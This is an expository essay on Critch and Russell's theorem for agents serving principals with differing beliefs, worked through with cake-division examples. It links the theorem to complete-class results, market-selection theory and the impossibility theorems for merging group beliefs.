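Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so their weights after rescaling are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the scores are reversed and the robot gives it to Bob, which carries out the bet that no fixed weighting could.

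The same calculation works for any starting weights. The robot's three actions still have the scores they had under the fixed-weight rule, except that the current weight now takes the place of the fixed one. Giving Alice everything is best if her current weight is above 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Giving Bob everything is best if her odds are below 1 to 2, and in between the robot splits the cake. A red cake multiplies her odds by 9 and a green cake divides them by 9. The starting weights therefore determine the policy as follows:

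| Starting weight on Alice | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

These are the five Pareto-optimal policies found earlier, the corners of the polygon's upper-right edge. At the boundary between two rows, the two policies tie, and any mixture of them is also Pareto-optimal.

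Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.2 and Bob with 0.8. If the cake is red, Alice's current weight becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and she still gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, her current weight falls below 0.03.

No starting weights make the robot split the cake whether it is red or green. The robot splits the cake only if Alice's odds are between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The top of that range is 4 times the bottom, but her odds after red are 81 times her odds after green. Whether Alice and Bob could both gain from betting depended on the same threshold of 4. If each were only 60% sure of their own colour, her odds after red would be just 2.25 times her odds after green, and the robot would split the cake every time if her starting weight were between 3/7 and 4/7.

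Starting weights don't always fully determine the robot's policy. When Alice was 90% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, she could offer him a deal in which a fair coin decided whether she got all of a red cake or they split it. This deal satisfies the theorem only if her starting weight is exactly 8/17, where giving her all of a red cake and splitting it score the same. Any coin, fair or biased, then satisfies the theorem, so Alice and Bob would have to specify the fair one separately.

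### When one principal has no weight

Like the Polytope Lemma, the theorem has a weakness when a principal's weight is zero. Suppose Alice has all the weight and is certain that the cake will be red. If it turns out green, the formula multiplies Alice's utility by a probability of zero and Bob's by a weight of zero. Every action then scores zero, so the robot may throw the cake away. A policy that gave a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob would have given Bob an expected utility of 27, and Alice would have expected to lose nothing by it, because she was sure the cake would not be green.

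Throwing the cake away is part of a policy that is weakly Pareto-optimal but not strongly so. Critch's first paper defines Pareto optimality in the weak sense, so there is no contradiction there. Critch and Russell adopted the strong definition but kept the lemma and its proof. Desai and colleagues returned to the weak definition. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that when the set of achievable utilities is convex, the weakly Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of utilities, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

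For a polygon like the reservoir's, a policy is strongly Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with all weights positive. Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, prove the same for the polygon's counterparts in more dimensions. A policy that maximises such a sum must be strongly Pareto-optimal, since an improvement for one principal that harmed nobody would raise the sum. For the converse, they separate the achievable points from the possible improvements with a flat boundary, along which a weighted sum is constant, that touches the improvements only at the policy itself. If one principal had a weight of zero, raising that principal's utility alone would leave the sum unchanged and the improved point would also lie on the boundary, so every weight must be positive.

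Critch and Russell's setting has finitely many actions, observations and steps, so the achievable points do form such a shape, and positive weights are enough to reach every strongly Pareto-optimal policy. If the robot can cut the cake anywhere, the edge may be curved, and positive weights can miss some of these policies. Suppose a share *x* of the cake is worth 60*x* − 30*x*², so the last crumb adds almost nothing for someone who has the rest. Giving Alice the whole cake is strongly Pareto-optimal, because she would lose a little by giving up any of it. But if Bob has any positive weight, the robot will give him some cake, because he values his first crumb far more than Alice values her last.

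Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. For example, the robot could first find all the policies that are best for Alice and then, among those, maximise a weighted sum that gives both principals positive weight. They prove that a point is strongly Pareto-optimal if and only if some finite series of such rounds selects it, where no weight is negative in any round and every weight is positive in the last.

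### The same result from statistics

In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski reaches the theorem differently, starting from a result about a single person who doesn't know which possible world is real. This person makes an observation, takes an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and on which world is real. A decision rule assigns an action to each observation. It is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one.

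This definition doesn't use the probabilities of the worlds, but the complete class theorem shows that, with finitely many worlds, observations and actions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some set of probabilities over the worlds. The proof repeats the ruler argument with one axis for each world, and the tilt of the ruler gives the probabilities.

Demski observes that nothing in the proof depends on the axes standing for worlds. They could just as well stand for people:

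| One person, several possible worlds | One agent, several principals |
|---|---|
| A possible world | A principal |
| Expected loss in that world | Expected loss by that principal's own prior |
| Probability of an observation in that world | Probability that principal gives to the observation |
| An admissible decision rule | A Pareto-optimal policy |
| Prior probability of the world | Starting weight of the principal |
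| Probability of the world after the observation | Current weight of the principal |

Someone who is unsure which world is real uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the worlds where their observation was likely. In the right-hand column, the same arithmetic shifts weight towards the principals who thought the observation likely. Without observations, the weights stay fixed, and the result is close to Harsanyi's theorem.

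Zero weights create the same gap here. Demski originally claimed that admissible rules always come from a prior that gives every world a positive probability. A reader objected with the example of forecasting a coin toss under a squared-error penalty. Always forecasting a zero chance of heads is admissible, because no other forecast does as well if the coin is certain to land tails. But that forecast is optimal only under a prior that gives heads zero probability. Demski conceded this but suggested that the original claim might still hold with finitely many actions. Van Rossum and Dollevoet proved that it does, because the achievable points then form a shape with flat sides.

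In another comment on the post, the same reader pointed out that any Pareto-optimal outcome can be described as maximising a weighted sum, but that people may have reached it in some other way, such as by bargaining. The "must" in statements of the theorem applies to the agent's actions, and an agent can comply by following a contract, a list of instructions or the formula itself. The friend who settles a bet about Michael Jackson's birth year can follow an instruction to pay Alice if the year is 1958 and Bob if it is 1959, without multiplying any weights.

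Demski jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem". Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens should vote on what they value and use betting markets to decide which policies will achieve it. Someone who bets badly under Hanson's scheme loses money but keeps an equal vote, whereas under Critch's they lose weight as a principal, which is the counterpart of a vote. Demski considers this harsh, but argues that it strictly improves on Hanson's version. The improvement is ex ante, judged by each participant's own prior.

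### The coin as a link between "is" and "ought"

The imaginary coin determines both how the world works and whose utility counts, so evidence that Alice's beliefs are right is also evidence that the agent should pursue Alice's goals. Desai and colleagues describe the agent's belief about the coin as a belief about which utility function is "correct" for the problem the agent is in.

Taken literally, this would mean the agent believes that either the world follows Alice's prior and Alice's utility ought to be maximised, or the world follows Bob's prior and Bob's utility ought to be maximised. Critch calls the coin a fiction and finds this reading a little unnatural, since people usually regard mixing "is" and "ought" in this way as a type error. Neither Alice nor Bob needs to hold such a belief, and each can revise their beliefs as evidence comes in without changing their values.

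Even so, Critch thinks the reading might help explain moral experience. Many people feel that moral questions have right answers that they can discover by observing the world. Suppose a person's mind contains several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and the person acts roughly as a Pareto-optimal agent for all of them. When observations favour one outlook's beliefs, its values gain influence too, and this might feel to the person like finding the answer to a moral question. Critch presents no psychological evidence for this possibility.

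The mathematics gives no reason to think that people who predict well have better values. Alice's values gain weight after a red cake because the coin ties them to her beliefs, which happens because each principal judges the policy by their own prior. Two separate coins would break this tie, with one deciding whether the world follows Alice's prior or Bob's and the other deciding whose utility counts. A red cake would then be evidence about the first coin but not the second. If the second coin were fair, the robot would keep weighting Alice and Bob equally and would split the cake.

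## How do the weights move over a long run of decisions?

Critch and Russell's example has only one cake, so the robot adjusts its weights only once. An agent that makes many decisions keeps adjusting them, and a small disagreement between its principals can add up to a large shift in the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob now get a cake every day, and each morning the robot sees the result of a coin toss before dividing that day's cake. Alice is sure that every toss has a 60% chance of heads, and Bob is sure that the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights. Each still values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and adds up the values across days.

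A head multiplies Alice's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tail divides them by 1.5. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the robot only needs to track the number of heads minus the number of tails. The robot's choices don't affect later tosses, so it can decide each cake separately, using the same thresholds as before. Alice gets the whole cake if her odds are above 2 to 1, Bob gets it if her odds are below 1 to 2, and otherwise Alice and Bob split it.

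| Heads minus tails | Alice's odds | Alice's current weight | Today's cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | All to Bob |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Split |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Split |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | Split |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | All to Alice |
| 10 | 58 | 0.98 | All to Alice |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.9997 | All to Alice |

If the first five tosses are heads, heads, tails, heads and heads, Alice and Bob split the first and third cakes and Alice gets the other three. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, her odds reach about 3,325 to 1. Tails would have to outnumber heads by 19 in later tosses before Bob got even half a cake again.

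With a single cake, a disagreement of 60% against 40% was too small to make a bet worthwhile. With two cakes it is large enough. Alice gives two heads a probability of 0.36 and one of each a probability of 0.48, so the second day's cake is worth 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 to her. Bob expects 20.4 as well, because he gives two tails a probability of 0.36. Later cakes are worth even more to both of them in advance:

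| Day | Each expects from that day's cake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 29.4 |

A robot with fixed equal weights would split every cake, which is worth 20 a day to each of them.

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the coin, and they may both be wrong. If it is actually fair, the robot splits the hundredth cake only if heads and tails have come up equally often, which has a chance of about 8%. Otherwise one of them gets the whole cake. On average, each gets a value of only 15.4 from it. The policy is still Pareto-optimal ex ante, because neither Alice nor Bob believes that the coin is fair.

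### How fast the weights move

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so

log of current odds = log of starting odds + sum of the logs of the likelihood ratios

Using natural logarithms, each head adds 0.405 to Alice's log-odds and each tail subtracts 0.405. Over a long run, her log-odds change at an average rate that depends on how far each person's probabilities are from the true ones. The right measure of this distance is *relative entropy*. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, multiply its true probability by log(true probability / principal's probability), and add up the results. Relative entropy is zero if the principal's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. With each observation, Alice's log-odds change on average by

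Bob's relative entropy − Alice's relative entropy

If the coin really has a 60% chance of heads, Alice's relative entropy is zero and Bob's is 0.081. Over 100 tosses, the log odds move toward Alice by 8.1 on average, which corresponds to the 3,325 to 1 in the table. Chance can change this a lot, because the lead of heads over tails averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 10. Leads of 10 or 30, which give odds of 58 to 1 or 190,000 to 1, would be unremarkable.

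Alice can gain even if her forecast is wrong, as long as Bob's is worse. If the true chance of heads is 55%, her relative entropy is 0.005 and his is 0.046, and her log-odds rise about half as fast as when her forecast was exactly right. If the true chance is 90%, the relative entropies are 0.226 and 0.551. The gap between them is then four times as large as when her forecast was exactly right, so her log-odds rise four times as fast.

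Relative entropy can favour the forecast that is further from the truth in percentage points. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each day. Alice puts the chance at 0.1% and Bob puts it at 10%, so Alice is slightly closer. Each day without the event multiplies her weight relative to Bob's by 1.11, but each day with it divides that ratio by 100. After 100 days with five events, Bob's weight relative to Alice's has risen by a factor of about 490,000. A principal loses far more weight by treating an event that happens as nearly impossible than by expecting it somewhat too often.

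The weights move slowly if the disagreement is small. The next table assumes equal starting weights and opposite forecasts, with Alice's forecast correct:

| Alice's and Bob's chances of heads | Each head multiplies Alice's odds by | Lead needed for a whole cake | Average number of tosses until Alice first gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 55% and 45% | 1.22 | 4 | 40 |
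| 51% and 49% | 1.04 | 18 | 900 |

Halving the disagreement from 20 percentage points to 10 makes Alice wait four times as long.

Starting weights matter less and less as observations accumulate, because they contribute a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose Alice is so confident in her forecast that she accepts starting odds of 1 to 100 against her. She then needs a lead of 14 heads before she gets a whole cake. If she is right about the coin, that takes 70 tosses on average instead of 10. Bob gains many early cakes, but in the long run the later ones will still go to Alice.

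### Why both principals expect to gain

With equal starting weights, the first toss moves Alice's weight to 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the rise has a 60% chance, so she expects a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Bob does the same calculation with tails in place of heads and expects 0.52 for himself. Someone who thought Alice and Bob were equally likely to be right would expect both weights to stay at 0.5 on average.

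Alice puts the chance that tails will ever lead by *k* at (2/3)ᵏ. That is 44% for a lead of two, when Bob gets his first whole cake, but less than 1% for a lead of twelve. She can therefore agree to a policy that could eventually give Bob everything, because she thinks that outcome is very unlikely. Bob likewise thinks a long run of cakes for Alice is very unlikely.

A disagreement moves the weights only if the agent observes something that bears on it, so a Pareto-optimal agent may seek out an observation that neither principal would otherwise care about. In the original example, with each side 90% confident, suppose the robot is in a dark room and can see the cake's colour only by switching on a light, which lowers Alice's and Bob's utility by 1 unit each. Without the light, its best option under equal starting weights is to split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. With the light, it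 can settle the bet, which is worth 26 to each after subtracting the lost unit. So it switches on the light, although the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows the theorem and tracked how its weights changed. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. One principal wants the agent to reach Goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach Goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery and that each move has a 0.2 chance of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't intend.

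The agent always sees where it is but doesn't know which principal is right about the ice, so its plan has to cover combinations of positions and current weights. Desai and colleagues computed an approximate plan from a sample of 331 such combinations, using a standard method called point-based value iteration.

The agent first ran in a world where moves always succeed. It set off towards Goal 2, in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves, and it turned downwards and went to Goal 1 instead. The likelihood ratios explain the change. The first principal gave each success a probability of 1 and the second gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied the first principal's odds by 1.25, and eight multiplied them by almost 6.

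Eight successes in a row are far from conclusive. They would happen about 17% of the time on slippery ice, so the agent would sometimes turn towards Goal 1 even if the second principal were right. The agent could turn back if a later move failed before it reached Goal 1.

In the second run, Desai and colleagues put the agent on slippery ice, and its first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for Goal 2. Later successes could not have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of failure, the failed move would only have divided the odds by 20.

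Desai and colleagues also examined how each run looked to the losing principal, since a principal who expects little more from the agent may be tempted to end the arrangement. From every point along each route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world that principal believed in and averaged the rewards. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until frame 9 and then dropped sharply. In the second, the first principal's expectations collapsed as soon as the agent slipped.

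The second result is harder to interpret. A principal who was certain that moves never fail has just seen one fail, and Bayes' rule doesn't define a belief after an event of probability zero. By assumption, the principal in the simulations still believes that moves never fail, now starting from the agent's new position. A real person would probably start to doubt that belief.

The experiment is very small, and the conference reviewers of Desai and colleagues' paper complained about this. One wanted more experiments, in a range of partially observable environments, and a more significant application. Another pointed out that the grid had very few states and that each principal's model allowed the agent to see its state completely, although the theorem covers agents that can't. This reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its actions from models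 it is given rather than learning them from rewards. Two reviewers doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work in practice.

The runs show that an approximate planner can reproduce the shift in priorities that the theorem requires. They don't measure how much the principals gain from that shift, because Desai and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that keeps its weights fixed.

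### The same arithmetic in markets

Economists studied how people with different beliefs should share risks decades before Critch and Russell. Wilson (1968) considered groups whose members share an uncertain payoff in *The theory of syndicates*. His main result concerned linear contracts, under which each member's payment rises in a straight line with the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that when members' beliefs differ, linear contracts are enough for a syndicate to exist but aren't always necessary.

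A Pareto-optimal division of a shared payoff already contains the likelihood ratio. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere and both people get some. Then one more crumb must add as much to the weighted sum if it goes to Alice as if it goes to Bob, or the robot could raise the sum by moving a crumb. For each person, this contribution is

starting weight × probability given to the observations × value of one more crumb

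If the observations raise Alice's probability relative to Bob's, she has to get more cake, until the value of her next crumb falls enough to restore the balance. When the value of a share is its logarithm, each person's share equals their current weight, so Alice would get 60% of the cake after one head and about 69% after two.

A market can produce the same shares without any agent to calculate them. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and bet all of it on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to their own probabilities. Alice puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and Bob does the reverse. The coin lands heads, and those who bet on heads share the whole $200 in proportion to their stakes, so Alice has $120 and Bob has $80. They bet the same way again, and after another head Alice has about $138 and Bob about $62. The ratio is 2.25 to 1, the same as her odds with the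 robot.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, analyze a market of this kind in which any number of traders have logarithmic utility and save the same fraction of their wealth each period. Traders buy securities that pay out if a particular event occurs. The ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by their likelihood ratio, and the price of a security is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities. These are the formulas a Bayesian would use to revise beliefs and make predictions, with each trader's forecast as a hypothesis and the trader's share of wealth as its probability.

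These formulas are exact only for logarithmic utility, and economists wanted to know whether accurate traders also end up with the wealth in other cases. Blume and Easley had shown in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) studied the question for traders who choose both their savings and their investments to maximise expected utility.

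*Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) explains Sandroni's answer. Suppose that markets are complete (people can trade claims on every possible event), all traders are equally patient, and at least one trader's predictions eventually become accurate. Then every trader whose predictions become accurate keeps some wealth, and everyone else's wealth dwindles to nothing. Attitudes to risk don't affect who keeps wealth.

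The version closest to Critch and Russell's theorem is in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), which studies Pareto-optimal allocations directly, whether or not a market produced them. It proves that only people's beliefs and patience determine whose consumption falls toward zero. The starting weights don't affect this, as long as they are positive.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) uses the law of large numbers to explain why people would agree to an arrangement that can ruin them. Alice is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at 60%, and Bob is certain that it will settle at 40%. Alice would give up all her consumption in futures where it settles at 40%, since she thinks they can't happen, in exchange for more in futures where it settles at 60%. Bob is happy to take the other side of the trade, and whoever turns out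 to be wrong is left with almost nothing.

Bob loses much more slowly if he can learn. If he starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely and revises his forecast after each toss, Alice's odds against him are only about 8 to 1 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, and about 26 to 1 after 600 in 1,000. The same learner would easily beat the stubborn Bob, with odds of about 405 to 1 after the first 100 tosses. Beker describes a general result by Blume and Easley that if two people learn by Bayes' rule and the truth is among the possibilities each considers, the one with fewer unknown quantities to estimate ends up with everything. In this example that person is Alice, who had nothing to estimate and whose forecast happened to be correct.

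### What the 2017 theorem added

The rule for moving the weights was therefore not new. Critch and Russell describe the form of their result as novel and cite none of the work by Wilson, Sandroni, or Blume and Easley. Desai and colleagues do not cite that work either, and two reviewers of their paper wrote that it was original as far as they knew.

Critch and Russell extended the rule to a much wider range of decisions. In the market models, the supply of goods doesn't depend on what anyone does, everyone can see which events have occurred, and the only decision is who consumes what. In Critch and Russell's model, the agent can change the world and may see only part of it, and its principals may disagree about what effects its actions will have.

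Blume and Easley assume that the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as a person's share approaches zero, so the loser's consumption shrinks but never reaches zero. Alice's and Bob's utilities lack this property, so a lead of only two heads is enough to leave Bob with nothing that day.

### When accuracy is not enough

A patient person can end up with more weight than an impatient person whose beliefs are more accurate. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. They prove that a trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. Suppose Alice is right about the coin but values each day's cake 10% less than the one before, while Bob values every day alike. Her index is −0.105 and his is −0.081. After 60 heads in 100 tosses,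 the evidence favors her beliefs over Bob's by 3,325 to 1, but the hundredth cake is worth only about 0.00003 times as much to her as the first. Taking both into account, the robot favors Bob by about 10 to 1 and gives him the whole cake. Alice loses little by agreeing to this, because she hardly cares about day 100.

Accurate traders can also lose if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe traders who are far too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. At those prices, the best choice for traders with correct beliefs may be to spend more now and save less. The optimists save more and eventually own everything. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Pareto-optimal allocations, because incomplete markets generally don't produce such allocations.

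The proof in *The Market Organism* assumes that the total amount to be consumed stays within fixed limits. If that total grows quickly enough, an extra unit can become almost worthless to the winners, and the formula can then hold even though the inaccurate traders still consume a fair amount.

If two people are equally wrong, neither wins permanently. With a fair coin, Alice's 60% and Bob's 40% are equally far from the truth in relative entropy, so her log-odds wander with no tendency to rise or fall, and each person will at times have an enormous advantage. In a draft they call very incomplete, Blume and Easley report that when an event has four or more possible outcomes, a trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish if their beliefs lie between those of the other traders who tie. This happens because any run of outcomes favours someone with more extreme beliefs.

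These theorems also don't cover every kind of belief. Beker reports a result with Emilio Espino in which an agent who never learns survives alongside one who does in a Pareto-optimal allocation.

Even when the more accurate person wins, valuable information can be lost. Suppose the true chance of heads is 52%. Alice's 60% is closer than Bob's 40%, so in the long run she gets all the cakes, and in a betting market the price of heads would approach 0.6. The average of their forecasts, 50%, is much closer to the truth than either forecast. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of the market models, in which the most accurate trader takes over and opposite errors can no longer cancel out. In its own model, some traders take account of a consensus forecast that emerges from the market.

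## Could the agent merge the principals' beliefs into one?

Instead of having the agent shift its weights, principals who disagree about facts could settle on one set of probabilities, such as the average of their own, and one utility function, such as the sum of theirs. The agent would then maximise expected utility like any single decision-maker, updating its one belief by Bayes' rule and keeping its weights on the principals fixed.

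Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, argues formally for this repair. His rule averages everyone's probabilities, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. He proves that, for three or more people, this is the only rule that meets six conditions. Four are mild: the rule treats people symmetrically, small changes in their preferences never cause abrupt changes in the group's preferences, nobody can impose a belief on the group, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone is.

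The result depends mostly on the other two conditions. The first applies when the group is indifferent between two policies and someone who had no preferences at all acquires some. If that person and the group agree on how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, the group must now prefer whichever policy that person prefers. The second is that the group's ranking depends only on the expected utilities the policies offer, so it trades one person's utility against another's in the same way every time.

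None of the six conditions requires the group to choose whatever everyone prefers. In the cake example, Brandl's formula leads to the even split, as any single belief would with equal weights, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the bet.

### Why one belief cannot replace two

Suppose a merged agent has one belief, which gives each state *s* a probability *q*(*s*), and one utility function *U*. Suppose also that it respects unanimity in the full sense of Harsanyi's premise.

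Harsanyi's argument still applies to whole policies. It uses only the fact that a coin toss between two policies gives everyone, including the agent, the average of the two expected utilities. So the agent's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own prior, plus a constant. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities.

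Now take any policy and change what happens in a single state *s*, replacing outcome *x* with outcome *y*. The agent's expected utility changes by *q*(*s*) × [*U*(*y*) − *U*(*x*)], and this must equal

*w*₁ × *p*₁(*s*) × [*u*₁(*y*) − *u*₁(*x*)] + *w*₂ × *p*₂(*s*) × [*u*₂(*y*) − *u*₂(*x*)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the principals' priors and *u*₁ and *u*₂ their utilities. Choose *x* and *y* so that Alice prefers *y* and Bob is indifferent. Bob's term disappears, which leaves

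*q*(*s*) × [*U*(*y*) − *U*(*x*)] = *w*₁ × *p*₁(*s*) × [*u*₁(*y*) − *u*₁(*x*)]

Neither bracket depends on the state, so if Alice's weight is positive, her probability for each state is the agent's probability times a constant that is the same for every state. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the constant is 1 and Alice's prior equals the agent's belief. The same argument applies to Bob. Everyone with a positive weight must therefore have the same belief as the agent and each other.

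The proof requires that, for each principal, there is some pair of outcomes or lotteries between which only that principal has a preference. Nakamura calls this condition Preference Diversity and notes that it is equivalent to the utility functions being linearly independent. The cake example meets the condition. Bob is indifferent between half a cake and a lottery that gives him the whole cake with probability 2/3 and gives it to Alice otherwise, since both are worth 20 to him. Alice prefers the split, which is worth 20 to her, to the lottery, which is worth 10. If the lottery's odds are reversed, Alice is indifferent and Bob prefers the split.

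With equal starting weights, the numbers that multiply Alice's and Bob's utilities in the Pareto-optimal sum are as follows:

| | Multiplies Alice's utility | Multiplies Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cake** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Green cake** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A merged agent would need each of these numbers to equal a probability for the colour times a weight for the person. The ratio of Alice's number to Bob's would then be the same in both rows, but it is 9 to 1 after red and 1 to 9 after green. These ratios are Alice's current odds, so the table can be split into one belief and one set of weights only if observations never change the weights.

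A merged agent can still choose well in a particular case, as the robot with equal weights did when Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their own colour. The proof shows only that an agent with a single belief must go against a unanimous preference in some choice among all the possible policies. Whether such a choice arises depends on what the agent can do, such as whether the robot can cut the cake anywhere.

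### When merging works

If Alice and Bob have the same utility function, the proof does not apply, because no outcome matters to only one of them. Pareto optimality then requires the agent to average their beliefs. In each state, the weighted sum multiplies their common utility by *w*₁*p*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*s*), which is the average of their probabilities at the starting weights. For example, if two town council members want exactly the same things from the reservoir but put the chance of a high survey at 60% and 30%, they can tell the manager to use 45%, assuming equal weights.

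With three or more principals, merging can also work in some cases where their beliefs differ and all of them have positive weight. Suppose Alice and Bob are both 90% sure that the cake will be red. Carol puts the chance at 50%, and her utility is the sum of theirs. With equal weights, the weighted sum of the three expected utilities is the same, apart from scale, as the expected utility of a single agent who has Carol's utility function and is 70% sure of red. But this depends on Alice and Bob having exactly the same belief. If Alice became slightly more confident than Bob, the weighted sum would imply a higher probability of red for her utility than for his, so no single belief would fit both.

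### The impossibility theorems

Economists and statisticians proved results of this kind long before Critch and Russell wrote about robots. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that turn individual beliefs and values into a group's. They made four assumptions:

- The group's belief depends only on the individuals' beliefs.
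- The group's values depend only on the individuals' values.
- If all individuals have the same belief, the group adopts it.
- The whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality.

They proved that the group's belief must then always be that of one particular person, a dictator, which rules out any kind of average.

In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked when two people who each maximise expected utility can have a compromise that also maximises expected utility and respects their shared preferences. With two people, the independence condition fails only if their utilities are identical or exactly opposed, apart from scale, or if one of them doesn't care about anything. Otherwise, by the proof above, the only such compromise between two people with different beliefs gives one of them no weight.

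Their 1989 theorem assumed that the value of a prize is the same in every state. A 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, drops this assumption, so an umbrella, for example, can be worth more if it rains. If these utilities can be told apart from the probabilities, the conditions for a compromise are still very restrictive.

Philippe Mongin dropped Hylland and Zeckhauser's assumption that the group must merge beliefs and values separately, and he needed to consider only one fixed set of people, not a procedure that works for every possible set. He used the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which each person's preferences reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities, and any event can be divided into less likely ones. He required the group's preferences to have the same form.

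The conclusion depends on how strictly the group must respect unanimity. The working paper *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) first shows that if the group must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility function and its probabilities must both be weighted sums of the individual ones. If either the individuals' utilities or their probabilities are independent of one another, some form of dictatorship follows. The same is true if the group only has to share strict preferences that everyone has, provided there is some minimal agreement among the individuals.

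Strong Pareto also requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when nobody objects. This rules out dictators, because the group would be indifferent whenever the dictator was, even if someone else had a preference. Under the same independence assumptions, no solution then exists, except in special cases where the individuals' beliefs or utilities are identical. Mongin's published article (1995) reports the same results, including that non-dictatorial solutions may exist when independence fails, as in the example with Carol.

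### Would a less precise belief help?

The trouble may be that the merged agent must assign a single probability to every event. It could instead use a range of probabilities and prefer one policy to another only if the first does better throughout the range, leaving other pairs unranked.

If each principal's belief is a range of probabilities, the agent can merge the beliefs when the ranges overlap. Suppose, as earlier, that Alice puts the chance of red at 50% to 90% and Bob puts it at 10% to 50%, and that each prefers a policy only if it is better across their whole range. If both prefer one policy to another, both prefer it at 50%, so an agent that adopts 50% and any positive weights will respect their agreement. If Alice's range starts at 60% and Bob's ends at 40%, the agent has no shared probability to adopt. Nakamura attributes to Danan and colleagues (2016) the general result that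 an agent that respects unanimity can use only probabilities that lie in the range of every principal with a positive weight.

Ranges have sharp edges, and Nakamura asks whether it would help to let plausibility fade gradually. In his model, each person attaches a penalty to every possible probability distribution. The penalty is zero for the distributions the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person prefers policy *f* to policy *g* if, under every distribution,

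expected utility of *f* + penalty ≥ expected utility of *g*

A far-fetched distribution has a large penalty, so it seldom prevents a preference. Alice and Bob can now each treat every probability of red as plausible to some degree. The agent's preferences have the same form and may even be intransitive, so Nakamura assumes much less about the agent than Mongin did.

He proves that, under Preference Diversity, an agent that respects unanimity must still add up utilities with fixed weights. Its penalty for each distribution must also be at least each principal's penalty multiplied by that principal's weight. The agent must treat some distribution as most plausible and give it a penalty of zero, so every principal with a positive weight must also give that distribution a penalty of zero.

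If Alice finds a 51% chance of red most plausible and Bob finds 49% most plausible, the agent must ignore one of them, even if each thinks the other's figure is almost as good. Gradual plausibility is more restrictive than wide ranges because the principals must agree on what is most plausible, not merely on what is possible.

### Why the mixture agent escapes

The robot that settles the bet on the cake is Bayesian, maximises expected utility, gives both principals positive weight, and has a Pareto-optimal policy. This is consistent with these theorems because the robot's belief covers the imaginary coin as well as the colour of the cake. In Critch and Russell's formal definition of the combined problem, a state is a pair consisting of a principal's name and a state of the world as that principal describes it.

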